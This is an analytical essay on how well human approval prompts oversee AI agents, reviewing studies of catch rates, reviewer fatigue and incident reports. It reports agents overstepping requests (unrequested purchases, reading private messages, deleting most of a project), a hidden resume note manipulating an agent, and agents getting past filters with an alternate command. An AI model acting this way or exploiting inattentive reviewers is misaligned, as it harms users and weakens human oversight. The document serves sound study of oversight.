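Google has put similar pressure on websites that don't use HTTPS, the encrypted form of a web connection. Since October 2026, Chrome has by default asked all users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) explained how Google would keep the warnings rare. Chrome doesn't repeat a warning for a site the user visits regularly, and it doesn't warn about private addresses such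 as those of home routers. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three.

Before the change took effect, Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted traffic and expected them to switch to HTTPS. *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that most users are now unlikely to see the warning. That could be a success if it means most sites are encrypted. But Google's published trial results measure how often the warning interrupts people, not how many attacks it prevents.

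Approval prompts could likewise push developers to build agents that need fewer dangerous permissions. But Windows developers couldn't switch off Microsoft's prompts, so the easiest way to spare their customers the interruptions was to make programs that needed fewer privileges. A company that sells an agent usually controls its prompts too, so it can reduce complaints by asking less often. Fewer prompts make users safer only if something else limits what the agent can do.

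### Forced password changes

Many organizations have required people to change their passwords every few months. This made more sense when computers were slow, because an attacker who stole a file of encrypted passwords might need months to crack them, and by then the passwords would have expired. A forced change could also lock out an undetected intruder.

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), tested whether making people change their passwords regularly locks intruders out. They obtained old passwords from more than 7,700 accounts at the University of North Carolina, whose users had to choose a new password every three months. They wrote a program that started from a person's old password and tried likely changes, such as adding one to a number at the end. Five guesses were enough, on average, to get into 17% of the accounts. An attacker who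 could make unlimited guesses against a stolen password file would find 41% of the new passwords within seconds.

Password expiry would still have locked out some intruders, because most of the new passwords survived that quick attack. But an intruder could have had up to three months to read the victim's email or set up another way in. The rule also burdened everyone whose password hadn't been stolen.

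Forcing people to change their passwords may even have made the passwords worse. Slashdot's *Frequent password changes are the enemy of security, FTC technologist says* (2016) describes a talk by Lorrie Cranor, then chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Cranor argued that people forced to change their passwords often choose ones that are easier to crack. She had asked the agency's social media staff why they were telling the public to change passwords often. They replied that it must be good advice, because the FTC made its own employees do so every 60 days. The staff had assumed there was a good reason for the rule and passed it on, with no intent to deceive. When Cranor took the matter to the agency's security managers, they asked for evidence, and she gave them the North Carolina study.

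The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes security guidelines for US federal agencies, advised against routine password expiry in 2017. Its 2025 revision changed the wording from "should not" to "shall not". Services that follow the guidelines must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen a password. The 2017 advice came seven years after the North Carolina study, and many organizations outside the federal government still have the old rule.

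### Phishing training

Many companies train employees against phishing by sending them fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks on the link lands on a page that explains the mistake. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) reports a large randomized trial of this method at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California.

The trial covered 19,789 employees and ran for eight months in 2023. The hospital system randomly divided them into five groups and sent each person one fake email a month. In four groups, people who clicked saw training, either a page of advice or an interactive exercise. People in the control group saw only an error message.

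On average, employees in the training groups were just 1.7 percentage points less likely to click. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a fake notice about their Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of the employees clicked at least once.

An attacker often needs only one click. The control group's click rate averaged about 13.8% across the ten emails in the trial. If an attacker sends such an email to 20 untrained employees who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 95%. If the training reduces the click rate to 12.1%, the chance is still about 92%.

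The effect was small partly because few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. People who completed an interactive exercise were later 19% less likely to click than those who saw one but didn't finish. The exercise may have taught them something, or more careful people may be more likely to finish. Completing a page of advice brought no such benefit, and people who completed several of these pages did worse with each one.

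Of the four kinds of training, the general page of advice had the highest completion rate, at 32.6%, and the general interactive exercise had the lowest, at 15.6%. A manager choosing between these two by completion rate would have picked the page of advice, even though finishing the training was linked to fewer later clicks only for the interactive exercises.

Ho and colleagues also looked at the hospital system's compulsory annual security course. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before. This is weaker evidence, because all the employees had to take the course and nobody assigned the dates at random. The comparison would also miss any benefit that lasted for years.

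Many earlier studies had found that phishing training works. Most took place in laboratories, where volunteers gave the material their full attention, in one case for 15 minutes. Some companies also saw click rates fall after training, but they had no untrained group for comparison, so the rates may have fallen because the later phishing emails were less convincing. A study of 7,089 Korean organizations found fewer security incidents where employees spent more time on training, though those organizations may also have had better security in other ways.

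Other randomized workplace trials have been less encouraging. In one, at a company with 14,000 employees, people who received training clicked more often than those who didn't. A smaller trial by the same group found that training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning people of consequences if they failed again. If a warning email works as well as training, organizations could send the email instead and spend much less.

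The San Diego trial was limited because it measured clicks rather than stolen passwords, and even the control group had to take the annual course. But it is good evidence that this kind of training, as employers commonly use it, adds only a little protection. Employers have other reasons to keep it. Insurers and regulators often require security training despite little public evidence for it, according to the University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training*. The US health department recommends monthly phishing exercises for medium and large healthcare organizations, so a hospital that dropped them because of the trial would have to explain why it had ignored official advice.

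### Seals and audit reports

Companies also use certificates to show customers that their security or privacy practices are sound. One of the best-known certificates for websites in the 2000s was TRUSTe's privacy seal. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Benjamin Edelman compared sites that had the seal with the other sites on a list of more than 500,000 popular ones. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. He disclosed that he sat on its advisory board. By SiteAdvisor's ratings, 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

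By these percentages, an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), Edelman attributed this to adverse selection, in which the sites that least deserve a certificate are the most eager to get one. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because it already has a reputation, but a dubious site gains more because visitors have no other reason to trust it.

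Even if untrustworthy sites are more likely to apply for a seal, a strict certifier can overcome this by rejecting them. Suppose they are three times as likely to apply as trustworthy sites, and every trustworthy applicant passes. The certifier has to reject two-thirds of the untrustworthy applicants just to make sites with the seal as safe as sites without it. If it rejects fewer, visitors would do better to treat the seal as a warning. Edelman found that BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better.

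TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion, saying that its process was rigorous, that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal, and that every successful applicant had to change something first. But the 12% has the same weakness as an approval rate, because it doesn't show whether the applicants that failed were the untrustworthy ones. A better argument is that TRUSTe's seal concerned privacy policies while SiteAdvisor measured other kinds of bad behavior, so a site could meet TRUSTe's standards and still send spam, though few visitors would have known the difference.

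In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of failing to carry out more than 1,000 promised annual checks between 2006 and 2013. The company paid $200,000 to settle. The missed checks undermine TRUSTe's description of its process as rigorous, though they don't prove Edelman's explanation.

Before a large company buys software, it often asks the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor describes and tests the seller's security controls, or for a certificate under the international security standard ISO 27001. Delve, a startup valued at $300 million, sold software to help companies get these documents quickly. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve of inventing evidence, writing the auditors' conclusions for them and sending customers to "certification mills" that approved the reports without real checks (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*).

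These accusations remain unproven, but several of Delve's customers have said they are moving to competitors. Delve disputes the accusations and says its reports resemble one another because they use standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates could explain why two reports describe a type of control in the same words, but not why an auditor reached a conclusion before seeing any evidence, if that happened. An investigator could settle much of the dispute by comparing the dates on the auditors' conclusions with the dates on the evidence, and by checking whether the controls in a sample of reports existed.

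The incentives are a problem even if Delve is innocent. The company under audit pays for the audit and wants a clean report quickly so that it can close a sale. Factories in Gujarat also paid for their own audits before researchers assigned their auditors at random. The buyer wants to know whether the software is safe but usually sees only the report. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on the certificates may be liable if the certificates turn out to be flawed.

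## Experiments on people approving agent actions

Researchers who study agent prompts have mostly had to run staged experiments, with planted commands, scripted assistants and paid or volunteer participants, whereas browser makers could measure their warnings on millions of real visits. In these experiments, people answering ordinary prompts stopped between 14% and about 66% of the bad actions.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

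The lowest figure comes from a covert test that Anthropic reported in August 2026, when it announced that automated review would become Claude Code's default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

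The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, chance could plausibly have moved the testers' refusal rate by only about two percentage points either way.

Anthropic also reported that automated review blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only six that it allowed. The other two combinations follow by subtraction:

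| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated review blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated review allowed | 6 | 110 |

People in this trial rarely caught what the model missed. They refused about 15% of the commands that the model blocked but only 5% of those it let through. Requiring approval from both the person and the model would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, a small gain for interrupting someone dozens of times a session. A person who saw only a few prompts a day might read them more closely, but the trial didn't test that.

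Testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session. They refused about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures compare different people. The drop could come from habituation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been clicking through quickly from the start.

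The early figure is arguably more worrying. Five out of six testers approved the dangerous command before a long session could have worn them down, which suggests the prompts were a weak check from the start. Shorter sessions would raise the share of testers who withhold approval to only about 17%.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Someone who thinks a machine is disposable has little reason to refuse a command that would wipe it, so the trial may make developers look more careless than they are at work. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, and the trial can't show which effect was larger.

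Anthropic's announcement doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. Claude Code's ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, they were more than four times as likely to refuse the dangerous command, so some of them were evidently reading the prompts. If they refused 13% of harmless prompts too, they were guessing. The announcement also doesn't report how many harmless commands automated review would have blocked in the same sessions, which makes the 89% figure harder to interpret.

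It also doesn't list the planted commands, so an outsider can't check whether a competent developer would agree with the company that they were "clearly dangerous." The swapped text may also have had little to do with what the agent was doing. A real attacker would try to make the command fit the task, which would probably make it harder for both people and the model to catch.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace the prompts with its own automated review. It described the trial in a few paragraphs of a product announcement. Willison pointed out that automated review would still have let through 11% of the commands. The security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, disputed a different result in the announcement and argued that automated review doesn't replace running an agent in isolation. Neither challenged the 13.6%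 figure.

The exact figure probably doesn't apply to developers in general. But the prompts would be a good safeguard in real work only if the artificial setting had made most normally careful readers careless, which seems unlikely.

### Seven things nobody asked for

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a much more favorable result among 113 US residents from outside the software industry. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day as it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up afterwards. The assistant attempted 18 actions, described in plain language. The user's requests required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as adding travel insurance that the user hadn't asked for.

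Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model had sorted the actions in advance, so that eight went through automatically and ten needed the user's approval, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

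The people who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions. They were about ten times as likely to refuse an action the user hadn't requested as one the user had requested, so they were clearly reading the prompts.

The table shows how many people approved each case of overreach when they saw a prompt about it. The numbers in the last column vary because people in that group saw a prompt only if their rule was "ask".

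| Overreach | Approved every action | Model chose when to ask | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
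| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| All seven | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

Yan counted the call to the airport as overreach because the user hadn't requested it, but most participants apparently thought it was helpful, so approving it may not have been a mistake. Excluding the call, the people who were asked to approve every action blocked about 68% of the overreach. A catch rate depends on which actions someone counts as bad, and that is harder to decide for a phone call than for a command that erases a disk.

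### Rules that led back to a prompt

People who wrote standing rules blocked only about 40% of the overreach, roughly 20 percentage points less than people who reviewed each action, even though the rules should have made the prompts less important.

Participants in this group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. Of the group's 245 cases of overreach, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules produced 199 prompts, of which participants approved 133.

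The few rules that settled a matter in advance blocked 31 of 46 cases, or 67%. If people had answered their 199 prompts as the approve-everything group did, they would have blocked about 61% of all the overreach, slightly more than that group blocked. The weaker protection therefore came almost entirely from how they answered the prompts.

Yan's experiment doesn't explain why the people who wrote rules approved so much more. Part of the reason could be that the strictest people had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts, which left the more permissive ones to answer. But this can't account for much of the difference in spending approvals, because 31 of the 35 people chose "ask" for spending, and 19 of those 31 approved the lounge pass. Even if the other four would all have refused it, 54% of the group would have approved it, compared with 32% of the people who were asked about every action.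 One guess is that writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger.

People did not always stick to their earlier answers. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked them whether an assistant should do certain things on its own. In 56 cases, someone had answered "never" about an action that later reached them as a prompt, and they approved it in 24 of those cases. They may have had good reasons to reconsider, since a concrete request can look more sensible than an abstract one. But enforcing "never" as a rule would have prevented them from changing their minds. For private information, the rule would not have blocked any required actions, because none of them needed that information.

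Yan assigned people to groups at random only at first, which is a weakness in the design. The group with standing rules ended up small, so Yan recruited more people for it alone. Among the 94 people initially assigned at random, the rules group still blocked 25 points less overreach than the approve-everything group, so the later recruits didn't create the gap. With only 16 people in the rules group at that stage, the true gap could plausibly have been anywhere from 10 to 40 points. The rules group also did worse than the group where a model chose when to ask, but that difference wasn't statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

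All three groups reported a strong sense of control, with no reliable difference between them, even though the people who approved every action blocked 50% more overreach than the people who wrote rules. A company that asked its users whether they felt in control would therefore have learned almost nothing about how well its permission system protected them.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative pages

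Yan's participants had to decide whether an action went beyond the user's request. Supervising an agent is harder when the web page is designed to mislead both the agent and the person. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this with 16 "dark patterns", which are designs that manipulate users, such as a data-sharing box that is already checked. Twenty-two people completed eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, doing another eight. Letting a recording play counted as approval, and skipping the rest counted as refusal.

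Across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation an average of 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time when supervising an agent. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but by the rates they report, people did better when supervising in ten tasks, the same in four and worse in two.

Some of the improvement also came from the agent. In an earlier part of the study, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations without help and had stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, people avoided the manipulation about 54% of the time when supervising, compared with 33% when working alone. With supervision, avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for pre-checked boxes but fell from 40% to 25% for pages that falsely implied the user had to register. Only about 11 people did each task each way, so the figures for single designs are very rough.

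Supervisors often succeeded without noticing the manipulation. Many stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. People reported noticing manipulation slightly less often when supervising than when working alone. They tended to look only at what the agent had selected. After the agent picked a product, one participant said, "I did not even see other ones."

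An approval prompt narrows attention in much the same way, since it shows the agent's chosen action but not the alternatives. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis that required judgment. In 86% of cases, they chose the option the agent had been randomly assigned to favor. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. But if the analyst would also have approved a different choice by the agent, the approval is weak evidence of what the analyst independently thought.

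*Are You Sure?* gave 303 people a compromised agent without telling them that the study was about security. In one task, a hidden note in a resume manipulated the agent helping them choose a job candidate. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, and 2.7% correctly identified it. Participants weren't answering approval prompts, so these figures don't measure how often people catch attacks at a prompt. But they suggest that users often won't suspect anything when a prompt appears.

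### Checking the work and missing the defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Looks Fine to Me* that making people engage more with an agent's work, a common remedy for careless approval, may not be enough. They gave 36 people who knew some Python six short programming tasks each and had a coding agent write the code. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two, it had an error that made the automatic checks fail. In the other two, it had a "silent" defect, which broke one stated requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

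Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. They weren't just clicking through, because in 65 of the 71 tasks they did some checking beyond the required minimum. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where that effort went:

- In 23 tasks, the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 40 tasks, people tested something the requirements gave them reason to worry about. In 35 of these, they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect.
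- In 30 of those 35 tasks they recognized the defect, and in 26 they fixed it. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

In one task, the program had to total a member's charges but wrongly ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a canceled charge would expose the error. A test with one charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero. The participant had to think of that test and then see why the answer was wrong.

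People were about as confident when they missed a defect as when they caught one. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Asking reviewers how confident they were would therefore do little to help a company identify those who had missed a defect.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In *Are You Sure?*, by contrast, technical experts were sometimes easier to fool, because they trusted the agent's process and looked less closely at what it produced. Expertise probably helps people find errors in code more than it helps them suspect that an agent is acting against them.

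Feedback may have helped too. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had really worked. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They checked about as often, but their checks were more relevant and they were better at recognizing what they had found. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

People also seemed more alert after a visible failure, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so this is weak evidence at best. If the pattern holds up, occasional visible failures would do little to keep people alert when an agent usually works.

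These participants had several minutes to review finished code and could run tests. Someone approving a command at a prompt has less time and usually less information. A rule forcing users to spend longer on each prompt might therefore produce more clicking and scrolling without catching many more dangerous actions.

### Why the catch rates differ

Two more experiments help explain why the same kind of safeguard stopped 13.6% of bad actions in one trial and 59.6% in another. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analyzed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approved or refused a coding agent's commands under time pressure. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports a study in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four versions of the prompt.

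| Experiment | Share of actions that were bad | Bad actions stopped | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding session | One planted command per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Wauters, timed game | About 34% | About 66% | Up to 59% for a single command |
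| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, prompt with linked evidence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

**Type of harm.** Some harms are much easier to recognize than others. Players in Wauters' game missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of commands that overstepped the task, such as opening a file of cloud passwords. In Yan's study, far more people objected to a public post than to a phone call. This makes the low result in Anthropic's trial more puzzling, because "clearly dangerous" commands should have been among the easiest to catch. If they were as obvious as the destructive commands in the game, the testers could have caught most of them by looking for them, and missed them mainly because they weren't paying attention. The game isn't a fair measure of ordinary developers, though, since players knew there were threats and many probably came from a programmers'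 forum that had discussed it.

**What the prompt shows.** *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tests this explanation most directly. Some of the requests in the study looked harmless on their own, such as sending an auditor a report built from raw invoices when the user had allowed only totals. With a conventional prompt, people stopped 45.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action raised this to 56.7%, and adding the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps raised it to 67.5%. People stopped 75.8% when the prompt stated the combined effect of those steps and linked to the evidence. The last improvement could be due to chance, and each group had only 20 people, but the overall increase is large.

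Better prompts took longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the linked evidence, so 50 prompts would take about 14 or 28 minutes. Displaying more information also doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it. Players of Wauters' game most often missed the command `npm run analyze`, which runs a script stored in the project. The game displayed the script just above the prompt, including the part that sent data to an outside server, but players still approved the command 65% of the time.

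None of these experiments compared plain language with raw commands. Yan's plain wording may have helped, but every participant saw the same descriptions, so the study can't show how much.

**Session length.** Anthropic's trial gives some evidence that people do worse after many prompts, but even its early figure of 17% is far below Yan's 59.6%, so fatigue within a session can explain only a small part of the gap. In Wauters' game, people also missed more threats toward the end, though they may have been rushing to beat the clock. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that sends a person 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because routine requests use up the attention needed for the dangerous one. That is plausible, but the paper models a tiring reviewer and didn't test real ones.

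**Share of bad actions.** People searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. The same may be true of bad actions in approval prompts, which can also be rare. Anthropic's testers, for example, saw only one planted command among what could be dozens of harmless ones. But this remains conjecture, because no approval experiment seems to have varied only the share of bad actions.

Yan's study accidentally compares two groups who saw different shares of overreach in their prompts. When a model chose which actions to ask about, seven of the ten prompts were overreach, but people blocked only 53.9% of it, no better than those who saw all 18 prompts. The people with fewer prompts may have relaxed because they knew a model was already screening the actions. Overreach was also far more common in both groups than in ordinary work, so the comparison is weak evidence of what happens when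 one prompt in a thousand is bad.

A rough comparison suggests that people become more permissive when bad actions are so rare that nearly every refusal would be a mistake. Suppose Yan's participants saw 1,000 prompts, ten of them bad, and refused the same shares of harmless and bad actions as in the experiment. They would refuse about six bad actions and 58 harmless ones, or 6.4% of all prompts. Claude Code users refuse less than half that share, though they review different kinds of actions.

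The experiments differed in what participants thought their job was. Yan told participants that their job was "to make decisions" as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant". Wauters' players also had nothing to do but judge commands. Anthropic's testers thought they were in a coding study, so each prompt interrupted something else. This difference may matter more than any of the others because it would explain why people who can recognize a dangerous command approve it, but it is untested. An experiment could give two groups the same coding session and tell only one of them that catching bad commands is part of the job.

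**Stakes.** A participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said they would have checked more on a high-stakes task, but that "these tasks felt low stakes". Others in an earlier set of interviews said they checked less when they were in a hurry. A developer at work may have both a live database to protect, which would encourage checking, and a deadline to meet, which would discourage it. None of the experiments varied the stakes, and the worst consequence of a wrong click was a lower score in a game.

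## What usage records, incident reports and surveys show

Logs of agent sessions, public reports of damage, and surveys and interviews with developers provide evidence from ordinary work rather than staged experiments. This evidence can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because nobody plants known threats there. It does show when people object to an agent's actions, how often they set agents to run without prompts, and what reasons they give.

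### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code can propose a plan before it starts a task, and the user can accept or reject it. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to take a single action. The company thinks this is because people scrutinize plans more closely than single actions, which is probably part of the explanation.

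But a plan also contains many choices. Suppose a user objects to 3% of an agent's choices and rejects any plan that contains one they object to. If a plan has 16 independent choices, the chance of rejection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. A user who gives plans and commands the same scrutiny could therefore still produce both of Anthropic's figures.

Rejecting a plan can also be an ordinary step in drafting it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers described going through several drafts of a plan with an agent and asking, for example, why it needed two classes or had arranged the folders a certain way. They did this partly because changing a design is easier than changing finished code. They also put a lot of effort into reviewing the finished code but rarely watched the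 agent while it worked. Refusing a command mid-task gains them less, because it holds up the work and they may have no better command to suggest.

Users may have fewer opinions about commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model reviewed the sessions and judged whether the person or the agent had made each important decision. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Someone who has left the choice of commands to the agent has little reason to refuse one unless it looks dangerous.

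These explanations are compatible with inattention, and the two percentages aren't enough to tell them apart. Many rejected plans were probably harmless but unwanted, so the 39% is better evidence that users care about the result than that they are watching for danger.

### Prompts that users never see

The approval rate covers only the prompts that appear. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic doesn't specify whether these are shares of all command-line users or only of those who had written rules, so the share of rule-writers who let the agent run almost any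 command could be either almost all or about half.

A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off, and 62% of users have at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Turning prompts off can be reasonable, for example inside a container that holds nothing valuable. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions were isolated this way.

Both habits should lower the approval rate. Allow rules remove the commands that users consider routine, so the remaining prompts should be more questionable. People who turn prompts off would probably have approved nearly everything, so the remaining users should be more careful. Yet users approve 97% of the prompts they see. If the sessions without prompts would have produced as many prompts as the others, users refuse only about 2.25% of the actions that Claude Code would have asked about by default.

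In an earlier post, Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93%. If the company counted prompts the same way both times, the refusal rate fell by more than half. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands as its models improved.

Experienced Claude Code users are more likely than new users to let it run unattended. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on a study by Anthropic. Experienced users do so in over 40% of sessions, but they also interrupt the agent more often, according to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a summary of the same study. People with hundreds of sessions are those who liked the product enough to keep using it, so the comparison doesn't prove that individuals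 change their habits.

OpenAI has published some comparable figures for its coding agent, Codex, though not the share of prompts that people approve. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 typical actions by Codex inside the company. Of these, 9,280 ran within a sandbox that limits what a command can reach. The other 720 needed to go outside the sandbox and would have interrupted a person under the default settings. Most of Codex's protection therefore comes from the sandbox, since prompts cover only about 7% of actions.

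Trębacz and colleagues also used a model to judge a sample of requests that OpenAI's employees had approved. The model's verdict matched the employees' decision in 99.1% of cases, and some of the other 0.9% may have been false alarms.

The employees had some of the same habits as Claude Code's users. A "sizable minority" allowed every command that began with "python" to run outside the sandbox without an approval prompt. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks turned off. The employees worked for a company that builds agents, so ignorance of the technology is unlikely to explain their habits.

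### Objections after the agent has acted

Developers object to agents' work far more often than they refuse prompts. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 session logs, mostly from Claude Code, that developers chose to publish. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in another 45.7%. These users were early adopters working on public projects, and a model classified their messages, but the contrast with a 3% refusal rate is too large to dismiss.

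Most of these objections came after the agent had acted. The logs contain about nine agent actions for every user message, so several commands had usually run by the time a developer complained. A developer can still fix a bug at that point, but it is too late to stop the agent from uploading a password.

Most of what developers object to can be dealt with afterward. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model to search 20,574 real sessions, some of them from an earlier version of the same collection, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer had visibly objected to something. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these episodes. In 90.5%, the developer lost time or trust but suffered no irreversible damage.

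That last figure is rough, because the model's severity ratings matched the researchers' only 64% of the time in a test sample. The method also misses any harm that the developer didn't notice or fixed without mentioning. Still, the figure suggests that developers can correct most of an agent's failures afterwards, so prompts before every action are a poor way to deal with them. Prompts matter most for the small share of actions that nobody can undo.

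### Reports of damaged and leaked files

Public incident reports contain many more of these serious cases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, where users publicly report software problems. The others came from social media, forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. Only 158 describe confirmed harm, while 49 demonstrate a possible attack and 83 point out a weakness without showing that it had hurt anyone.

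The researchers judged that most of the 290 cases had more than one cause. Failures in the software around the model, such as a filter that the agent could get past with a different command, contributed to 218 cases, mistakes by the model to 168, and problems with user review to 105. Of those 105, automatic approval played a part in 80 and a prompt that gave the user too little information played a part in 31, so at least six involved both.

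In many of the 80 cases, nobody had seen a prompt about the harmful action, so these cases provide little evidence about how well people judge the prompts they read. They are still evidence against relying on prompts, because a safeguard doesn't protect people who switch it off. For example, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The protection might have prevented this, but only if the user had been willing to leave it on during the first task.

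The 31 cases of uninformative prompts are more direct evidence against the prompts themselves. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a shell script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. The user had to understand the script to approve a one-word change. The user could also choose never to be asked about that editing command again.

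Incident reports can't show how many harms prompts prevented, because when someone refuses a dangerous command, there is usually nothing to report. Suppose one agent attempts 1,000 dangerous actions and its users stop 900, while another attempts 100 and its users stop none. Both agents cause 100 harmful incidents, so the reports would look the same even though only the first agent's prompts prevented any harm.

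For similar reasons, the reports can't show whether turning prompts off is dangerous. Automatic approval contributed to 28% of the cases, and 25% of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with prompts off. These similar percentages don't show that prompts make no difference, because the reports cover 13 products over two years, while the session figure covers one product in 2026. Also, no one knows how much riskier the tasks were in sessions without prompts.

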